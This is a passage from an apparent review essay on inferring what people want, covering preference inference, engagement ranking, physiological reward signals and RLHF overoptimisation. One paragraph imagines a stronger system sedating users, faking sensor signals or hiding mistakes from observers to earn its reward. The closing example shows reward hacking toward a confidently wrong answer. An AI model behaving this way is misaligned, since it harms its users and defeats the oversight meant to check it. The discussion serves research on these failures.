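| How often someone who prefers sleep scrolls anyway | Probability that she prefers scrolling, after five nights | After the remark as well |
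|---|---|---|
| 12% | 99.995% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% |
| 70% | 76% | 54% |
| 88% | 50% | 27% |

The rows differ only in the assumed lapse rate, but that changes the result from near-certainty that she prefers scrolling to a fairly good chance that she prefers sleep. What she says has little effect on the result when lapses are rare, but it is the only evidence when people scroll equally often whatever they prefer.

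The calculation also treats the five nights as separate pieces of evidence. If they all had one cause, such as a miserable week at work, they might provide little more evidence than a single night. The odds would then be 7.4 to 1 before the remark and 2.8 to 1 after it. A sleep recorder would barely change the odds, because once the developer knows that she scrolled, a reading of five hours is about equally likely whichever she prefers. The reading would still be evidence about her need for sleep.

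Watching her for longer doesn't solve the problem if the developer has to learn the lapse rate from the same log. Suppose she scrolls on 80% of nights over a year. The log fits equally well whether she prefers scrolling and goes to bed early on the other 20% by chance, or prefers sleep and lapses 80% of the time.

### The same behaviour from opposite desires

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes:

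p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy, π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Three explanations of the scroller's behaviour show how much the possible explanations can differ.

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | She wants to scroll and does what she wants |
| Anti-rational | −R | She wants to sleep and always does the opposite of what she wants |
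| Indifferent | Anything, including zero | She would pick up the phone whatever she wanted |

Economists and computer scientists already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear if the observer can watch a fully rational person in enough different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so in statistical terms the reward function is not identifiable. The consequences could be severe, because whatever a system does to serve the person, there is a reward function compatible with the evidence under which its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

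Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but that preference gives little reason to reject the anti-rational explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs to the program for the rational explanation produces the anti-rational one, so the two are almost equally simple. The indifferent explanation is also simple, because its planner only has to store the policy and ignore the reward function.

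The explanation we would consider correct is probably longer than these. It has to record every bias and its strength, and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the correct explanation is longer, because nobody has formally defined it, but they argue for this from the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

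### Replies

One objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. If a woman eats lunch every day, we don't seriously consider that she hates food and is very bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this, and conclude that humans must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake. A developer could build them into a system.

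This settles easy cases like lunch but helps less with the scroller, because her friends may disagree about whether she is weak-willed or simply likes her phone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which judgements of what is rational differed between and within cultures, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Another reply is to learn people's biases from data. Some researchers have inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Others start from the standard choice model and let an algorithm adjust it to a person's systematic errors. Learning biases works best on tasks where the goal is already known. If a man is trying to win at chess, his losing moves are mistakes, and a system can learn what kinds of mistakes he makes. It then has to assume that he makes similar mistakes where his goal is unknown, but his errors at chess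 may have little in common with, for example, late-night lapses in self-control.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but an observer who could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. If Alice were human, the observer would also have to know which brain activity represents the cards, and nobody can read a brain that well.

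The simplest way to get more evidence is to ask the person what she wants. Speech is also behaviour, so the proof still applies, and if she were perfectly anti-rational, she would also lie about what she wants. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is modest, and it rules out many strange explanations. The theorem shows that inference needs some assumption of this kind, but not that all such assumptions are equally doubtful.

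### How far a small error spreads

Any practical model of human behaviour will be slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the common models tolerate. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates none. The exponential model still identifies the best behaviour if people make quite different mistakes from those it predicts, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. Someone who prefers sleep meets this condition if they lapse on 30% of nights, but not if they lapse on 70%.

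A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. A wrong value of β causes no error on this scale. But if the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5, at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same holds for mistakes about how actions lead to new states.

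Suppose, for example, that a reward function adds 90 for entering a room and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount rate of 0.9, the penalty is worth 90 at the time of entry, so the reward and penalty cancel and don't affect behaviour. An algorithm that assumes a rate of 0.9 therefore can't determine whether the person's reward function includes them, or how large they are. If the true rate is 0.91, the penalty is worth 91, and each visit results in a net loss of 1. If both were a hundred times larger, the net loss would be 100, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

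Real people's reward functions probably don't contain huge rewards and penalties that happen to cancel out, and an algorithm could be designed to exclude such functions. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but the restriction must not exclude the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those conditions hold, better psychological models will steadily produce better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have. The two sets of results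 are compatible, and nobody has shown which better describes ordinary human behaviour.

Later work helps separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that if a person's behaviour can be explained by a reward function slightly different from their own, the inferred one is also only slightly wrong, even in new environments. This applies to someone who is a little confused about the task, but not to the scroller if she prefers sleep, because the reward function that best explains what she does at night is the reverse of her own.

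Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that using the wrong model of how a person chooses is a bigger obstacle to inference than the person's irrationality. When the algorithm had the correct model of a person's bias, the bias sometimes made the inference easier. The inference was far worse when the algorithm wrongly assumed the standard choice model. In one case, a simulated short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see far enough ahead to notice a better one. Under the standard model, this choice made sense only if the nearby reward was almost as good. An algorithm using that model could make the same mistake about a person who reaches for the phone without thinking about tomorrow.

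*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of how a person makes decisions still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. The algorithm gives no warning when this happens. People also change as they learn. Someone in her first week with a new app, for example, may still be finding out whether she likes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even researchers who allow for human error have mostly assumed that people's policies stay fixed.

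### Rankings lose strength of preference

Many developers collect only comparisons, in which a person says which of two responses is better. This data is ordinal, meaning it ranks responses without measuring how much better one is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only ordinal data can always pick the language model a person would most prefer.

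In one illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one question, while model B has slightly better style on two others and so wins two of the three comparisons. For someone who values the correction at 100 and each style improvement at 0.2, model A is better by 99.6. Someone who values the correction at only 0.1 would make the same three comparisons but prefer model B. An algorithm that receives identical data from both people has to give them the same model, so one of them will get the model they value less.

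The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each option. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and the same is true of an answer without dangerous medical advice. The frequencies are almost the same, although the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

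Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people for cardinal data, which measure how much better one response is than another. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five people, who stated how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. Each judgement took roughly 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then tested whether the extra information led to better decisions.

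In the cleanest test, the candidate models differed on only three questions, so people could say directly which model they preferred. Across 401 cases, an algorithm that used the payments favoured a model the person liked at least as much as the alternative 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a standard method that used only the order. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in these the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because some people were indifferent.)

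Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model using data on how much people would pay for the response they preferred. It favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, almost the same as the 51.1% for a model trained without the payment data. When the comparisons were weighted by how much people would pay, the gap was larger, at 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained with payment data did worse on questions of style, as we would expect if it gave up small improvements for larger ones. Both models were still weak, winning 5.9% and 3.8% of their contests against GPT-4 on a standard test.

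These results support the argument that strength of preference matters, but money is an imperfect way to measure it. The payments were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by exaggerating. To keep generous people from dominating, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's answers by their spread. This removes rich people's advantage, but it also treats someone who cares intensely about the answers as equal to someone who barely cares. The zero-one rule had a similar problem.

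### Are preferences the right target?

Better data and better models of people would improve a developer's estimate of someone's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong thing for an AI system to maximise. They object to treating preferences as basic, because people usually form them from values and reasons. A man may visit his mother instead of going to a concert out of love or guilt, or because he promised, but a utility function would only give the visit a higher score. He may also have no fixed way of weighing duty against music, in which case any numbers the algorithm finds are partly artefacts of the method.

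Preferences can also change in response to the system that is trying to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, and that these preferences have several layers, from passing impulses to long-term commitments. A system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences has no reason to distinguish between helping people get what they want and changing what they want. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if a manipulative advertisement persuades someone to buy a product, a system that assumes purchases reflect preferences will conclude that the person really likes it. Such a system could score well by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy.

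Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, instead of simply maximising the satisfaction of people's preferences. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. We already judge doctors and teachers this way. For example, the requirements of a teacher's job don't change because a pupil wants to skip every lesson.

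For the scroller, a standard might require a video app to stop playing at the bedtime she has set unless she chooses to continue. The app could follow this rule without knowing whether she prefers the phone or sleep. But people would have to agree on the standard, and the app's owner, who earns money from late viewing, will want a different one from her doctor. Standards could limit how much a system relies on inferred preferences, but a general assistant would still need to find out what each person wants before it could help with most tasks. To book someone's holiday, for example, it has to infer whether they would rather go to the mountains or the sea.

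## Training systems on bodily signals and on engagement

A developer can also reward a system for producing a signal, such as a calm pulse or another minute of viewing, without first finding out what a person wants. The system then learns to produce that signal, whether or not the person gets what they need. Researchers have tried this with bodily signals in small experiments, and social media companies have done something similar with engagement for more than a decade.

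### A driver's pulse

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used drivers' pulses to teach a simulated car to avoid crashes. When people are startled or anxious, less blood reaches their fingers with each heartbeat, so a sensor on the finger records a smaller pulse wave. Four licensed drivers each wore a sensor while steering through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view out of the car. On later parts of the same drives, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. The error from random guessing was 0.21 higher on average, but always guessing the driver's average would have been a harder standard to beat.

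The signal is attractive because it can come early. In one recording, the pulse wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. A car that loses points only when it crashes learns nothing from a near miss, whereas a predicted pulse gives it feedback at every moment. McDuff and Kapoor combined the two kinds of reward:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

The tasks were to keep up speed, to travel far from the start and to reach a goal. Over ten training runs, the car learned faster from a suitable mixture of the two rewards than from either alone, and a λ of about 0.25 worked well. On the speed task, it also did better than a car rewarded for its distance from the wall, so the network had apparently learned more than how close the walls were. But when the predicted pulse dominated the reward, the car hardly moved, which was safe but no use to someone who wants to get somewhere.

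The car learned from the network's predictions and had no passenger whose pulse it could change. The experiment therefore shows that a bodily signal can speed up learning, but it does not show that the resulting driving would make anyone calmer.

### Spectators' faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi drive badly around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The spectators' pay depended on its score. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, so the spectators had no reason to try to teach the taxi.

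Software extracted face and head movements, and a neural network learned to guess from them which of the three events had occurred. The network never has to identify an emotion, which avoids the hardest problem with reading faces. The method works as long as people's faces differ between good and bad events in this setting.

The test was to rank the three events from best to worst using only the reactions. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing scores 0 on average. Six of the researchers tried it with the objects disguised and averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than guessing. The network did significantly better than guessing on new recordings of the same spectators.

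Ten new people then watched a taxi that updated its estimate of the rewards from their faces as it drove. For nine of them, the taxi earned more than a taxi that moved at random. For seven, the set of rewards it finally estimated as most likely was one that leads to the best driving. The team also adapted the network to rank eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish, using the pooled reactions of 14 of the original spectators. Its ranking correlated at 0.70 with the correct one.

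These results are encouraging, but the spectators had money at stake and little else to look at. Someone cooking dinner while a robot tidies the kitchen will also react to the radio and burnt onions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people sometimes smile in frustration.

### Brain responses to mistakes

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a brief electrical response called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect it through electrodes on the scalp. The response is involuntary, so a person can give feedback without pressing a button or interrupting the task. In 2015 Iñaki Iturrate and his colleagues used such responses to teach a controller to move a cursor, and later a robot arm, to a target.

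*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for treating the brain response as a yes-or-no signal, and notes that many need calibrating for each user. Newer work uses the estimated probability that an observer would see an action as a mistake. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), researchers added this estimate, at several different weights, to the reward of an agent controlling a robot arm. The agent otherwise received only an occasional reward for the task itself.

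| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

The best weight raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the results varied by roughly 40 points either side of most of these averages, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. At the highest weight, the arm did worse than it had without any brain signal. With the simulated car, too, the bodily signal was useful as a supplement but harmful when weighted too heavily.

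EEG recordings are also brief, and blinking or other activity easily contaminates them. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores an alternative, functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen. The aim is to relate these readings to how well an agent is performing. Blood oxygen changes over several seconds, so this method may be better for judging a stretch of behaviour than a single wrong move.

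An error response gives a robot very little information. If the robot reaches for the wrong cup, the response may indicate that something went wrong, but not which cup the person wanted or how much the mistake mattered. The person also has to notice the mistake. If nobody sees a robot put peanuts in the dinner of someone with an allergy, the robot will get no error response.

### What a stronger system could do

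None of these agents could touch a person or tamper with a sensor. A more capable system rewarded for a calm pulse could sedate its user, talk them out of anything exciting or send the sensor a false signal. A beta blocker, for example, slows the heart without removing whatever the person fears. A system rewarded for avoiding error responses could make its mistakes where nobody was looking, or work too fast for anyone to follow. If it were rewarded for smiles, it could tell jokes while the work went badly.

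These cases are hypothetical, although the car that hardly moved is a mild version of the same problem. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a robot is adapting to their face could deliberately make expressions to steer it, which might be dangerous in a busy hospital corridor. They also worry that companies could record people's reactions to adverts or political messages without consent and use them to make the messages more persuasive.

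The risk is smaller when the signal measures something close to the need itself and the system can do only a few things. Automated insulin pumps, for example, adjust their doses to keep a patient's glucose within a target range. A patient who sleeps on the sensor can still cause a falsely low reading, so engineers have to plan for errors even in a signal this direct.

### How engagement ranks a feed

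Engagement has a much longer record. When someone opens a social media app, the company's software typically predicts how likely they are to click on, like or reply to each available post. It then adds up the predictions, giving each kind of action a weight:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe this as the core of most large feeds, though companies often add hundreds of other terms. Engineers train the prediction models on past behaviour and choose the weights partly by experiment.

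The weights given to likes and replies can determine which post ranks higher. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking an infuriating political post and a 1.5% chance of replying to that. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and the political post scores 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425. The political post ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

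### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what Twitter's ranking showed people in February 2023 with what they said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

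| Measure | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

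Engagement was of some use as a guide, because overall people wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the latest ones. But they wanted the political tweets chosen by the ranking less than the latest political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent and stated preference gave opposite results for political tweets.

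Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of about 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and readers felt happier. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It cut hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. A user who asks for a more pleasant feed may therefore get one that rarely disagrees with them.

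This side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility towards the other side fell sharply without people seeing more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was tiny, and the ranking algorithm had picked about half of it. With a wider choice, people might have wanted to see more of the other side's civil tweets.

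The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people who have to rate every tweet may be more reflective than people who are scrolling. The audit also covered a single moment for each person, so it can't show what the ranking does over months.

The accounts people follow aren't a neutral baseline either, since people may have found some of them through the ranked feed. In an experiment reported in 2026, Germain Gauthier and his colleagues randomly assigned American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the ranking on increased engagement and led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Switching it off had no comparable effect on political opinions, perhaps because people kept following the same accounts.

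### Values and toxic posts

Epstein and colleagues looked for the same conflict in people's broader values, such as caring for others, tradition and independence. They recruited 715 American users of X in late 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then compared each person's own ranking of the values with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed. The average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But the values that the feed ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

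Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. If people reply to argue, and the ranking weights replies heavily, each argument will bring them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because only 149 people provided data on their own engagement, and replies were rare. If it is right, a company could fix part of the problem by giving replies less weight, since likes and reposts seem to be much better evidence of what people value.

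Two experiments suggest that removing unwelcome content can reduce use. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts, and their own posts became less toxic. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a platform replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts. Their time online fell by 35% over a month, and they shared 20% fewer toxic posts.

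The drop in time is hard to interpret because a random feed also removes the cricket and cookery videos people enjoyed. Toxic sharing fell by less than time did, so users shared about 23% more toxic posts per minute than before (0.80 / 0.65 = 1.23). Some apparently wanted this material enough to keep finding it. The conflict with business isn't inevitable, since Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which ranking hostile political posts lower did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

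### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that maximising engagement could harm users even if a company cared only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

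In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item, such as a video, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user watches another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing and still cost W each. The expected length of a session, T, and its net value to the reflective self, S, are therefore:

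T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if S would be negative. The table shows examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
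| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If a company changed its content and sessions grew from five items to six, it couldn't tell from session length whether the user had gained 0.5 or lost 1. If it kept increasing the content's moreishness, sessions would lengthen until p reached about 0.71, where the net value to the user is zero. Beyond that point, the user would suddenly quit. When only moreishness changes, the longest sessions always come from content that leaves the user with no net value.

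Moreish content isn't always bad, because people may also get more out of it. If v rises with moreishness, as in v = 1.5 + 0.8p, the net value climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.86. More engagement means less value only when the extra minutes taken by the impulsive self lose more value than the better content adds.

The model assumes that the reflective self is right, though the late-night scroller's morning judgement could be mistaken. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit. People who underestimate their self-control problems, as participants in the screen-time experiment seemed to, might keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

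### The defence from retention

Companies can reply that users control whether they come back, so retention, the rate at which people return to a platform, should fall when content holds their attention but leaves them dissatisfied. This is partly right in the two-selves model, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

Ranking by predicted engagement seems to bring people back. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 participants, most of them from seven large platforms. Several companies represented there had kept some users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, and those users returned less often and spent less time. In published experiments from 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Those feeds also contained 70% more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more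 on Instagram, because the normal ranking uses quality filters as well as predicted engagement.

Some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. Workshop participants thought actions that take more effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, mattered more than quick ones. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but the company says retention rose in the long run.

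Retention is better evidence of value than a click, but people may return even when they get little from each visit. In the table above, a user who gets 3.0 from each visit and one who gets 0.2 both return. A student who wishes nobody on campus used Instagram may open it every day because being the only one to leave would be worse. A company that maximises session length while checking that people still come back could end up giving them barely enough value to return.

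### Surveys and quality scores

To learn what logs don't record, companies ask a small random sample of users about individual posts, for instance whether a post was "worth your time". Engineers train a model to predict the answers from the post, the user and the user's behaviour. They then add the predicted answer to the ranking score, so the survey affects rankings for millions of people who never saw it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

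The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A correlation that low can still help a company rank billions of posts, but it is a poor guide to whether one person will value one video. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Many people give a 4 or 5 out of 5 to almost anything, so YouTube offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question for the answers it will produce. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

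Some results are public, mostly through leaked documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it predicted which posts people would dismiss by clicking the small cross in the corner. Ratings on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was linked to higher long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

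Quality scores rate a post regardless of who is looking at it. Paid raters can supply the scores, or software can look for signs of spam and clickbait. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown within three months. Facebook stopped using some quality scores to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week experiment, the typical length for deciding whether to launch a feature, could have led both companies to the wrong decision.

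Users can also state their wishes through settings, but few do. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When the company hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. As with pension plans, most people's settings reflect the default more than what they want.

None of these repairs has produced a measurable improvement in people's lives as a whole. Changes in ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test a major change meant to promote meaningful interactions, and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and people who had gone without it for six months. Small effects could still add up over years, and an average can hide harm to a few people,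 such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos. Workshop participants had more success with narrow aims, such as protecting teenagers from strangers' unwanted messages.

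## Training systems on human comparisons and ratings

It is hard to tell from clicks whether an explanation was clear or advice was sound, so chatbot developers also ask people to judge the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they turn these judgements into a reward and train a language model to maximise it.

### From a pick to a trained model

Training usually starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples. It then has four steps:

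1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model, usually another language model adapted to produce a single number, so that the answers raters prefer tend to get higher scores. The standard choice model links the gap between two scores to the probability that a rater picks the first answer.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future.

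The reward model lets developers score millions of answers that nobody has rated. But it learned from answers like those the original model wrote, so its scores are less trustworthy for unusual ones. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

training reward = reward model's score − c × distance from the original model

The distance is the KL divergence. It is 0 when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the original would rarely have written. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

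Developers collect comparisons partly because judging a poem is easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models. Raters of early versions of Anthropic's model Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while some products offer only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Most developers who collect graded comparisons train only on which answer the rater preferred.

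### What a rater's pick measures

A rater who picks between two answers is stating a judgement, so the pick is closer to self-report than to revealed preference, even though it has the form of a choice. Choices are informative largely because people give something up and live with what they get. Someone who compares two answers about a tax return doesn't have to file the return, and a paid rater usually earns the same whichever answer they pick.

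Paid raters also judge on other people's behalf. In 2022, OpenAI wrote its raters several pages of instructions on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A ranking made under such instructions partly measures how the rater understood them. A nurse who compares medical answers against a guideline may be a better judge of what a patient needs than the patient is, but her choice isn't evidence of what either of them wants.

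Users who rate answers to their own questions have more at stake, but they usually rate them before acting on them. A man who asks how to confront his brother can tell at once whether the reply is clear and sympathetic, but he can only guess whether the conversation will go well. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, including limited counterfactual reasoning, limited attention and a lack of the expertise needed to check an answer. All three apply here. To rate the reply well, the man would have to imagine how a different reply would have turned out, and he may have thirty seconds and no training in family disputes.

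Lambert mainly objects that the reward model compresses too much into one number. Honesty, tone, length and the rater's own taste all affect the score, so making an answer longer can raise its score as much as making it more accurate. He adds that people's preferences change during and after the rating, which makes it risky to collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

### Human feedback beside other signals

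Developers now combine human feedback with several other signals. If a request has a right answer, a program can often check the response, for example by running code against tests. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when they want a kinder tone. Programs can also produce some comparisons. For example, a developer asks for a description of the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without, and a program confirms which answer obeys the instruction. Developers can also have an AI system judge answers in place of a person.

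*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that training now often includes data generated from written principles, sometimes called a constitution, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Voudouris and colleagues find human judgement at every stage, from selecting data to auditing the finished system. Written principles also depend on human judgement, though the people who write them can think about a rule for weeks, while a rater has to choose between two answers quickly. Nobody outside the companies can say how much the principles and the feedback each contribute because, as Lambert notes, the companies rarely publish their preference data or let others trace its effect on the model's behaviour.

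### Too much optimisation

A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward can be useful at first and harmful later. A model gives one of three answers to a question. The reward is 0.6 times the answer's true quality plus 0.4 times a misleading feature, such as a confident tone, that only answer C has. Training with the distance penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / c) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table uses c = 0.1 for mild training and c = 0.02 for strong training.

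| Answer | True quality | Reward | Share before training | After mild training | After strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average reward | | | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Mild training helps because it mostly shifts the model from B to A, and the reward correctly ranks A above B. Strong training shifts the model to C, the rare answer that the reward overvalues. A developer who tested the reward on pairs of answers from the original model would probably miss the problem, because only about 4% of random pairs include C.

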